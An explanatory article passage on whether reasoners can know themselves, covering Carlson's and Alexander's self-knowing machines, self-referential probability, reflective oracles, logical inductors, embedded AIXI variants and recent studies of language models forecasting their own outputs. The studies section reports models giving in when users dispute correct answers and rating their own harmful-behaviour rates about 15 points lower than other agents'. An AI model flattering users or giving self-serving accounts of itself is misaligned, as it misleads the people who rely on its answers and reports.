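Under the first formula, there is a particular program that the machine knows prints exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows φ. Under the second, the machine knows only that some such program exists, much as people know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which. Reinhardt showed that the first formula leads to a contradiction if the machine knows all the assumptions in the table, including factivity. He conjectured that the second does not, and Timothy Carlson proved this in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's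 strong mechanistic thesis* (2001).

The proof is hard because the machine's list includes Kφ → φ for every φ. Together these statements mean that everything on the list is true, so a direct proof of the list's truth would be circular. Alexander (2018), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, explains that Carlson avoided this by replacing K with a series of operators for what the machine knows at different times. The times are ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers. A claim about truthfulness can then refer to knowledge at an earlier time. Carlson showed that, at certain times, waiting longer adds no new knowledge of statements about earlier times, which allowed him to remove the time labels. Alexander proves a weaker version with simpler mathematics, for a machine that knows less about its own reasoning.

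Koellner notes that these results rule out any argument from the standard assumptions to Lucas's conclusion, even with the usual principles about truth added, because the assumptions are compatible with the knower being a machine.

Carlson's machine knows its truthfulness only in a limited sense. Alexander (2020) points out in *Self-referential theories* that it knows infinitely many statements, one for each φ, rather than one statement that everything it knows is true. The result also depends on K not applying to code numbers. Alexander (2012) cites in *The Rule of Global Necessitation* a 1980 theorem by Richmond Thomason about reasoners that can refer to sentences by number. Under otherwise standard assumptions, such a reasoner believes every sentence if it accepts that whatever it believes is true.

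A programmer can write a program that lists the consequences of the axioms of Carlson's machine and give the machine the program's text. The machine can then confirm, for any sentence the program prints, that the program prints it. But the machine can't know that the program prints exactly what the machine itself knows.

### Knowing one's own program

In *A machine that knows its own code* (2018; journal version 2014), Alexander constructs a machine with the opposite strengths. It knows exactly which program it is and knows only truths, but it doesn't know that it knows only truths.

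1. For each program n, write a list of axioms, Σ(n). It contains the assumptions in the table except factivity, a set of axioms saying "I know exactly what program n prints", and, for every axiom A on the list, the further axiom KA.
2. Write a program that takes any text n and prints everything that follows from Σ(n).
3. Use the recursion theorem to get a program n that does this with its own text.

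Without the third step, the axioms would usually be false. For example, if program n printed nothing, Σ(n) would imply that the machine knows nothing, even though the machine was printing theorems. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n prints exactly the consequences of Σ(n), so the axioms about the machine's code are true.

We can show that the machine is factive by reading Kφ as "program n prints φ" and checking that each axiom is true. The axioms of logic and arithmetic are true. The axiom that the machine knows what follows from what it knows is true because the program prints every consequence of its axioms. An axiom KA means only that the program prints A, which it does because A is an axiom. All the axioms are therefore true, and so is everything that follows from them. This proof isn't circular, because factivity isn't one of the axioms.

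The machine can't reach the same conclusion. It can translate K into a statement about what program n prints, so by Löb's theorem it knows Kφ → φ only for sentences φ that it already knows.

Adding an axiom that the machine is truthful would not help. If we added this axiom, factivity, in step 1 and repeated the construction, we could use the eight-line proof to derive a contradiction from the new axioms. The new program would then print every sentence, including false ones, so the added axiom would be false.

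We can, however, build a second machine that knows the first one's program and knows that it is truthful, so neither fact is unknowable in itself. Alexander describes an endless series of machines in which each one knows the exact program of every machine, including its own, and knows that all the earlier machines are truthful. The sixth machine, for example, knows that the first five are truthful but does not know that it is truthful itself.

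Carlson's and Alexander's machines both have error-free self-models, and Alexander's machine even has its exact program. The theorem therefore limits which truths a self-model can contain together, not how accurate it can be. The two machines run different programs, and a machine that learns something new about itself prints a different list, so its code in this sense has changed. The two examples therefore don't show that one machine could choose which of the two facts to learn.

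### Mistakes, deadlines and evidence

These results are about machines that never make mistakes. Benacerraf admits that he might be an inconsistent Turing machine. The theorem allows a fallible reasoner to believe correctly that it is program e and to believe wrongly that it is always right. An idealised machine with these two beliefs would deduce every sentence from them. People can hold contradictory beliefs for years without doing this, because they don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe.

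The machines also have unlimited time. Koellner points out that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, yet an ideal knower knows all of them. A real reasoner has limited time, but this doesn't prevent the contradiction, because the proof takes only eight lines. Putting a deadline in the claim itself helps more. Suppose a reasoner claims only that whatever its program prints in the first million steps is true. The corresponding sentence is "program e does not print this sentence in its first million steps". The reasoner can prove this sentence and print it later without making it false.

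K also covers only what the machine can establish with mathematical certainty. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, notes that someone who can't prove that they are machine e may still have very good inductive evidence that they are. For example, an engineer could show a machine the code it is running, and the machine could check that the code gives the same answers as it does on a million questions.

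One might object that a machine without a proof of its own truthfulness has only beliefs, not knowledge. Alexander replies that calling them beliefs would suggest the machine might assert something false, when we can prove that it never does. He adds that such a machine could be useful even if it didn't know that it was truthful.

A machine that knows it is truthful must still keep evidence about its code out of its proofs. If it used "I am program e" as a premise, and this were true, it could follow the eight lines to a contradiction.

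## Can a reasoner hold correct probabilities about itself?

A reasoner can hold correct probabilities about itself even in some cases where every definite prediction would be wrong. Suppose a modified version of Ismael's box receives a number p instead of a colour, where p is the announced probability that the box will flash green. The box then flashes green with probability 1 − p. An announcement of 0.9 is wrong because the chance of green becomes 0.1, but an announcement of 0.5 is correct even though the box reacts to it, because the chance of green is then also 0.5.

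This makes 0.5 a fixed point, a prediction that stays correct after the predicted system reacts to it. Whether a box has a fixed point depends on how it reacts to predictions.

| Chance of green after the box receives p | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.6, whatever p is | 0.6 |
| 1 − p | 0.5 |
| p² | 0 and 1 |
| p | every p |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, 0 if p is above 0.5, and 0.5 if p is exactly 0.5 | 0.5 |

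### When a correct forecast exists

Let f(p) be the chance of green after the box receives the forecast p. A correct forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, a continuous f must equal p at some p from 0 to 1. The box that switches at 0.5 has no correct forecast because its chance of green jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through 0.5. Randomising at the threshold, so that the chance of green there is 0.5, would make 0.5 a correct forecast. So would a slightly blurred sensor that made the chance of green fall steadily from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51.

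The idea dates from 1954. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani applied it to public forecasts of prices, which producers read before they decide how much to supply. Herbert Simon applied it to election forecasts. Suppose that 60 percent of voters favour a candidate, but each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers her vote by half a point, because some people prefer to help the underdog. A forecast of 60 percent would then produce a vote of 55 percent, and a forecast of 55 would produce 57.5. A forecast of about 56.7 percent would come true. Both papers relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which extends the argument about f to any number of quantities that a forecaster announces together.

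A forecast that accounts for the voters' reaction can still be informative, since people can tell from 56.7 percent who will win. For the box, a forecast of 0.5 is correct but much less informative. It doesn't help anyone predict which light will come on, and it isn't self-prediction in the sense of stating the output.

If a program that forecasts itself uses no randomness, its code already determines what it will do. Its next output is therefore a mathematical fact, like a digit of π, and has no objective chance for a forecast to match. A probability for such a fact has to be correct in some other sense. Three constructions from the 2010s provide such senses, each with a different drawback.

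### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a formal language can contain a probability function for its own sentences. They were looking for a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that no consistent language with enough arithmetic can contain a predicate that picks out exactly its own true sentences. The theorem holds because such a predicate would let one write "this sentence is not true".

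One standard reply is to discuss a language's truths only in a second, richer language. Another is to treat some sentences as undefined, meaning neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the four researchers' objection to the second reply: nothing limits how many sentences are undefined, and there is no way to test within the language whether a given sentence is one of them.

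Their alternative is a function P that gives every sentence a probability. P has to be coherent, which comes down to three rules:

- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- Every tautology has probability 1.
- Every contradiction has probability 0.

P also gives probability 1 to every theorem of some chosen system, such as set theory. Adding a symbol for P to the language lets it express statements such as "the probability of φ is below 0.3". From here on, P(φ) is the function's actual value for φ, and P('φ') is the language's expression for that value.

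Ideally, P's probabilities about its own values would be exactly right. For all fractions a and b, P(φ) would lie between a and b if and only if P assigned probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between a and b. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no such P exists. Suppose a box flashes green unless P assigns probability 1 to the sentence G, "the box flashes green". Then G means the same as "P('G') is below 1".

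1. Suppose P(G) is below 1. Then P is certain that P('G') is below 1. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1 after all.
2. Suppose P(G) is 1. Then P is certain of G, and so certain that P('G') is below 1. By the "only if certain" half of the rule read backwards, P(G) is below 1.

The repair is to drop the backward half. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, P still assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does, but a statement about P's own values can now have probability 1 without being exactly right. In the example, P(G) can now be 1. P then assigns probability 1 to the statements that P('G') is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on, and also to the statement that P('G') is below 1. The last statement is false, by an amount smaller than any positive fraction.

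The box with its threshold at 0.5 gives a less strange result. Let G now mean "P('G') is below 0.5", the condition for the box to flash green. If P(G) were 0.7, P would assign probability 1 to P('G') being between 0.6 and 0.8, so P(G) would have to be 0. If P(G) were 0.3, the box would be certain to flash green according to P, so P(G) would have to be 1. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to P('G') being between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and equal probability to its being "below 0.5" and "0.5 or above".

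An onlooker who can read the exact value does better than P. The value is 0.5, not below it, so the onlooker knows that this box does not flash green. P's answer is correct only in the sense that it is consistent with P's other beliefs, including those about itself.

The proof that such a P exists repeats the fixed-point argument for infinitely many sentences at once. For any coherent assignment of probabilities, many coherent assignments are certain of every true statement about it of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b". The proof must show that some assignment is certain of all such statements about itself. It uses Shizuo Kakutani's version of Brouwer's theorem, which applies when each point is mapped to a set of points instead of a single point, much as a box that may randomise can respond to p = 0.5 with any chance.

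Kakutani's theorem shows that P exists but doesn't give a way to calculate it, and no program can. Suppose a program could calculate any value of P to within 1/3. By the recursion theorem, another program could obtain its own text, use the first program to estimate P("I will print 1"), print 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and print 1 otherwise. This second program always finishes, so the formal system can prove what the program prints by following the calculation. P("I will print 1") is therefore 1 if the program prints 1 and 0 if it prints 0. But if it prints 1, the estimate is at least 2/3, which makes it print 0 instead, and if it prints 0, the estimate is at most 1/3, which makes it print 1 instead.

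P also can't be certain of the general statement that it knows its own values in this way, since a contradiction would follow. It therefore has this self-knowledge without being certain that it does, just as Alexander's machine was truthful without knowing that it was.

Later work has tried to set out more general rules for such probabilities. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) proposes two sets of axioms that keep ordinary logic and treat probability as a predicate that applies to the names of sentences. These axioms deliberately allow self-reference, unlike Reinhardt's K, which attached to sentences directly and avoided it.

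### Oracles that may answer at random

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano defined a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about machines that can consult it. The machines can toss coins, so each has some chance of printing 1. Each question is whether a given machine's chance of printing 1 is greater than a given fraction p. The oracle must answer yes if it is, and no if the machine's chance of printing 0 is greater than 1 − p. Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose between them at random.

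This freedom is enough to handle the box. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine's chance of printing 1, for green, is greater than 1/2, and then prints 1 exactly when the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the chance of green is 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to say yes every time. Then q would be 1 and the chance of green would be 0.
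- If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to say no every time. Then q would be 0 and the chance of green would be 1.

So q is exactly 1/2, and so is the chance of green. If the machine queried the oracle about 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes a fifth of the time, which makes the chance of green 0.8. The box in the table needed to randomise at its own threshold, whereas here all the randomness comes from the oracle.

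Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means a program can produce a series of estimates for each of the oracle's answers that converges to the right value, but there is no general way to tell when the estimates are close.

Their program searches through partial oracles. At stage 10, for example, a partial oracle covers only the first ten questions on a fixed list and gives each a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 1/1,024. The program runs the machines in those questions for ten steps each and checks that none of them breaks the rules so far. It then tries to extend the partial oracle to eleven questions, with finer probabilities and longer runs. If it can't, it goes back and tries another branch. Because a reflective oracle exists, some branch continues forever, and the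 answers along that branch converge.

An oracle that predicts what machines will print does not solve the halting problem. A machine that never prints anything has no chance of printing 1 or 0, so neither of the oracle's rules applies to it. Any answer is then allowed, so the oracle's answers don't reveal that the machine runs forever.

Leike and colleagues prove this with another machine that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If every reflective oracle could be used to decide halting, a machine could calculate the probabilities of the limit-computable oracle's answers. It could then calculate how likely the oracle is to say yes when asked whether the machine will print 1, and print 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong. The machine in the earlier example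 couldn't defeat the oracle this way because it could only ask for one random answer, not calculate the probability behind it. A similar argument shows that no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly.

The oracle was used to solve a problem about learning. An agent that starts with a range of hypotheses about another agent will learn to predict it if one of the hypotheses is true. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and it is hard to meet when both agents learn. Leike and colleagues describe a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only opponents that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to these beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's hypotheses include the other's real strategy. If the hypotheses also include tit for tat,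 which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer among them.

An agent that predicts a class of machines optimally usually has to be more powerful than all of them, so it can't belong to the class. Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class that does contain its own optimal predictors. The class includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class, so an agent's hypotheses can include agents exactly like itself.

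### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) introduces logical inductors, which are computable and assign probabilities to facts that a reasoner could in principle work out but hasn't yet, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. Standard probability theory can't represent doubt about this digit, because its value follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and anything that follows from a certainty must also be certain. A reasoner that has its own program text but hasn't finished running it is uncertain about its own output in the same way.

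A logical inductor revises its probabilities each day as a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, the process might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents.

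A trader is a strategy that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. Its rule for day n must be computable in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses are judged by every assignment of true and false that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50, and from then on it makes 50 cents every day. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no such trader can exploit.

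The number-reading box is a problem here too. Suppose it flashes green tomorrow if and only if tomorrow's price for a share in "the box will flash green tomorrow" is below 50 cents. A trader could plan to buy at any price below 50 cents, when the share would pay out, and sell at any other price, when it would pay nothing. Both trades would be profitable, so the trader would trade at every price.

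Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring the number of shares traded to vary continuously with the price. A permitted trader might buy 100 shares at 49 cents, fewer as the price rises, and none at 50 cents, then sell above that. This in effect gives traders a slightly blurred view of prices, which serves the same purpose as the blurred sensor on the box.

The algorithm finds its prices in three steps:

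1. It combines more and more traders into one large firm. It caps each trader's possible losses and gives later traders on the list less weight, so that the firm's total losses stay limited.
2. For any set of prices, it considers adjusting each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at it, while keeping the price between 0 and $1. By Brouwer's theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit.
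3. It searches through fractions until it finds prices so close to these that the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n.

The firm's gains over all days therefore total less than $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

A logical inductor often learns a pattern long before anyone can check it. Suppose a program takes an enormous time on each input but always prints 0, 1 or 2. For each n, the statement "on input n, this program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down. The inductor's price for the nth statement on day n approaches $1, even if the calculation won't finish for a billion days. If the price kept falling well short of $1, a trader could profit by buying shares in these statements and waiting for each to pay out $1.

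The same reasoning applies to statements about the inductor's own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on introspection covers any sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that can be written down efficiently. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the inductor's probability for φₙ on day n. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between the bounds aₙ and bₙ, at least a small margin from each, the inductor's probability on day n for "Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ" approaches 1. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the bounds by at least the same margin, that probability approaches 0. The margin can shrink towards zero over time but must stay above it.

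The theorem guarantees nothing about values within the margin, which is where the case of the box falls. For each day n, let Gₙ be the sentence "the inductor's probability for Gₙ on day n is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probabilities for these sentences converge to 0.8. They compare this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become confident that it is false, it becomes true, so your probability stays near 80 percent.

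The inductor's price on any day is a definite number, so a box that reads it always has a definite response. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the calculation and check whether the price was 0.7999 or 0.8001, but no fast trader can reliably tell in advance. Traders would buy if green looked more than 80 percent likely and sell if it looked less likely. The proportion of green flashes also keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 percent. The inductor's probability is therefore correct in a sense that P's was not, because it matches the box's behavior over many days.

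A logical inductor's current probabilities also come to match what it expects its later ones to be. As n grows, the probability it gives φₙ on day n approaches its expected value for the probability it will give φₙ on some chosen later day. So it does not keep giving a statement a low probability while expecting to give it a high one later. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 95 percent, it would already give it at least 95 percent.

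The exact theorem allows an exception for statements like those about the box. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Given that its later probability for green is exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns green a probability close to 0, because the box doesn't flash green at exactly 0.5. Given only that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, it assigns green a probability of about 0.5. An inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect to be more accurate than its later self on paradoxical statements like these.

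This avoids part of the Löbian obstacle, because the inductor comes to rely on later reasoning of the same kind as its own without first proving that this reasoning is sound. But the theorem is about beliefs, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to spend time on.

An inductor's beliefs about consistency are similar. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor that follows its proofs becomes almost certain by day n that no proof of up to 2ⁿ symbols ends in a contradiction. The same is true with any computable function in place of 2ⁿ. Yet its probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1, because both that sentence and its negation are compatible with the axioms, and an inductor keeps some probability for each.

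If someone asks the proof-searching version of Quiz "Will you print no in reply to this question?", it searches forever, provided that Peano arithmetic is sound. An inductor observing Quiz would never become certain that the search goes on forever, but it would learn not to expect an answer within 2ⁿ steps, or within any other computable bound. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with consistent beliefs in the limit can become certain of every true statement of the form "for every x", and "I will never print no" has this form.

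### Guarantees without a deadline

Almost all these guarantees hold only in the limit. They describe how the inductor's probabilities behave as the number of days grows without end, so they don't show how accurate any probability is on a given day. One could replace its probabilities on the first million days with any others, and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the inductor will have the right answer to a particular question about itself on a particular day.

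A user also cannot work out how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement φ and any probability below 1, a day by which the inductor would give φ a higher probability than that if φ had a proof. If φ has no proof, the inductor's probability settles below 1, so it would miss one of these deadlines, which would show that φ has no proof. If φ has a proof, a search would eventually find it. Running both checks side by side would decide which statements have proofs, and no program can do that.

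Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The running time of their algorithm depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions, and they did not try to make it efficient. A version that used only faster traders would run faster but detect fewer patterns.

A logical inductor can therefore run on a real computer, whereas P and reflective oracles cannot. P is consistent from the start, so a program that could compute it could contradict it. An inductor becomes consistent only over time, so it can still be wrong on the day a program uses it to estimate its own probability of printing 1 and then does the opposite.

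### Agents that forecast their own actions

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Like Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, it is separate from the world it predicts. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it.

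*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Its "joint AIXI" treats its own actions and observations as a single sequence that one program might have produced, and predicts both. But its real actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter ask what could happen in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the actions.

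In the simplest example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then observes the same digit. A person would quickly notice this pattern, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict the copied digit reliably. No program can produce such a sequence, and joint AIXI itself might never produce one, so the theorem does not show that a working agent would fail.

Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities for the next digit so that they add up to 1 removes this failure. They can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers stop after a while. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, they become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this correction, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict every computable world without randomness, whatever actions the adversary chooses. They doubt that the result extends to worlds with randomness, but the question is open.

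Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about both its environment and its own way of choosing actions. It predicts how it will act later and picks the best next action given that prediction, instead of planning its whole future. According to Wyeth and Hutter, its guarantees assume that an optimal way of acting is among the possibilities it considers for itself. Reflective oracles can supply a suitable range of possibilities.

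Wyeth and Hutter think highly of a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, because its hypotheses include worlds with agents like itself. Since some reflective oracle is limit computable, a program can approximate this agent better and better. The one serious limitation they see is that the agent has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the theory applies to an agent that improves its own reasoning.

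Self-AIXI treats how it acts and how its environment works as independent. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that each include the agent, so an agent's actions can be evidence about everything else.

This matters most when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two copies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets $4. An agent that regards the other's choice as fixed will always defect, since this brings $1 more either way. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares $3 with $1 and cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational, and Meulemans and colleagues hold that it is.

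If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions provably converge to the true probabilities, including those of its own actions. Reflective oracles make it possible to construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe. Two such agents can predict each other consistently, without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict that I predict".

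The convergence covers only what actually happens. An agent that never takes an action, like Demski and Garrabrant's agent that always turned left, gets no evidence about what would follow from it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove that their agents come close to doing what is best by their own beliefs, which may still be wrong about actions the agents never take.

They also point out that AI agents built on large pretrained models have a similar structure, since a single model predicts both the agent's observations and its actions. Those models have no reflective oracle, and no one has proved that they have a correct hypothesis about themselves.

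## How well do language models predict their own behaviour?

Language models can predict some features of their own behaviour, but they make many mistakes that no theorem makes unavoidable. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write an answer, it computes these probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

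To test self-prediction, researchers usually describe a prompt to a model and ask how it would respond. They then give it the prompt in a separate conversation and compare the response with the forecast. The second conversation doesn't contain the forecast, so the model can't react to it, just as Ismael's box couldn't react to the forecast in the sealed envelope.

### The best possible score

Models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time. A forecast of "yes" for a single run will be right 80 percent of the time, and no forecaster can do better, however much it knows about the model, unless it knows the random numbers the run will use.

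A model can get close to this 80 percent ceiling if it can run the prompt first. If it runs the prompt once and forecasts the same answer again, it is right 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it runs the prompt 11 times and forecasts the more common answer, it is right about 79 percent of the time. But each trial run takes as long as the run it is meant to predict.

Researchers can avoid the ceiling by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely token, and a perfect forecaster would be right almost every time. Researchers can also ask for a forecast of how often a behaviour occurs, since "80 percent" can be exactly right even when single runs can't be predicted reliably.

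### Training models to predict themselves

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and co-authors included self-prediction in a set of tests of situational awareness, which Lindsey (2026) reviews in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, predicted their own outputs fairly well. In another test, the model had to predict which of two rules it would follow when both fitted the situation equally well. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

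In *Looking Inward* (2025, first released in 2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour better. One prompt asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The self-prediction question asked for the second letter of the answer the model would give, so a model that would answer "Togo" should output "o". Other questions asked whether an answer would be an even number or would favour making money. The models had to answer at temperature zero, without writing out any reasoning.

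Each model trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The figures below are for six sets of questions held out of training.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% |

Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. After training, they did clearly better but were still wrong at least half the time.

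Binder and colleagues then asked whether a model had learned anything about itself that another model couldn't learn from the same examples. They trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples as Llama had been trained on. Llama predicted itself better by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. In every pair they tested, the model predicting itself did better.

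Researchers also changed a trained model's behaviour by training it further on another model's answers to certain kinds of prompt. This also changed its answers to other prompts, and its forecasts of those answers shifted to match. The model couldn't have made the new forecasts from a fixed set of facts about its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. While calculating its reply, a model could work out that it would say "Togo" and then pick out the second letter, without writing the word. This would also help explain why the models had trouble predicting longer outputs. To predict the third word of its answer, a model also has to work out the first two, because the third depends on them. Even after training, GPT-4o couldn't beat the simple guess on this task, and the models struggled to predict features of whole stories.

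### Predicting a habit

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated this kind of training on newer models, with similar results. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from 45.8 to 73.6 percent accuracy in predicting its behaviour on single prompts. But the training hardly helped the models predict how they tend to behave across many prompts.

The main study covers nine sets of tests and models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one test, a user disputes a correct answer, and the researchers measure how often the model gives in for each school or university subject. They then ask the model to predict its rate in each subject. They score the predictions by correlation, where 1 means predicted and actual rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

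| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

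The best way to predict a model's behaviour was to measure other models, without using its own self-reports. Self-reports seem to describe fairly well how AI systems behave in general, but to capture little of how they differ from one another. They missed these differences even in some tests where most of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so similarity between the models does not explain the failure.

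The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models were not noticeably better at reporting on themselves, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a change to a prompt would affect them. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini in all ten. When asked beforehand, both models had predicted that the addition would not change their answer.

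In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 percent probability that its code for a task would use one of Python's built-in functions, such as max. The code did so in only one of five runs. If 92 percent had been right, a count that low would come up only about once in 5,000 sets of five runs. Zeng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures. Across nine types of question and 18 models, they found that models had some skill at predicting their own behaviour, but a lot of room for improvement.

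### Can a model know more about itself than an observer can?

A model has what researchers call privileged access if it can use information about itself that an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs doesn't have. Llama's 17-point advantage over GPT-4o looks like evidence of it.

Song and co-authors challenged that reading in a 2025 study of judgements about language. According to Lindsey's summary, they argued that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and that every model resembles itself most. Once they accounted for this similarity, they found no further advantage for self-prediction. Lindsey concludes that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing.

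The objection explains the advantage but doesn't remove it. If Llama predicts its own behaviour by doing the calculation it would do anyway, it has a useful method that GPT-4o lacks. But an observer with a similar enough model could use the same method, so the information isn't private.

Another experiment by Song and co-authors shows more clearly a model learning about itself from its own text, as an outside observer could. Earlier work had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its temperature setting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when Song and co-authors asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it reported a low temperature. Another model that read the same text could guess the setting just as well.

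The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without training them for the task. When asked to predict a particular word among the first ten of an answer, models scored between 38 and 60 percent. Across all the paper's tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

Naphade and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and measured how often it chose each one after reasoning. When they asked it to predict these choices without reasoning, its predictions were much closer to the measured rates than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. They take this as proof that models have access to their later decisions.

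Their own analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. Asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma's text, which they think leads to more careful analysis. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted its considered choice better because it analysed the dilemma more carefully, without drawing on any knowledge of how it reasons.

Two other studies repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison, using questions about how changes to a prompt would affect a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on examples of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Zeng and colleagues found that a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could predict its own, but another pair of models showed an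 advantage for self-prediction.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion by a different method. It measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helped a separate model predict the first model's behaviour in related cases. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones. For some models, this advantage could have come from their written reasoning, which the other models hadn't seen, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning first.

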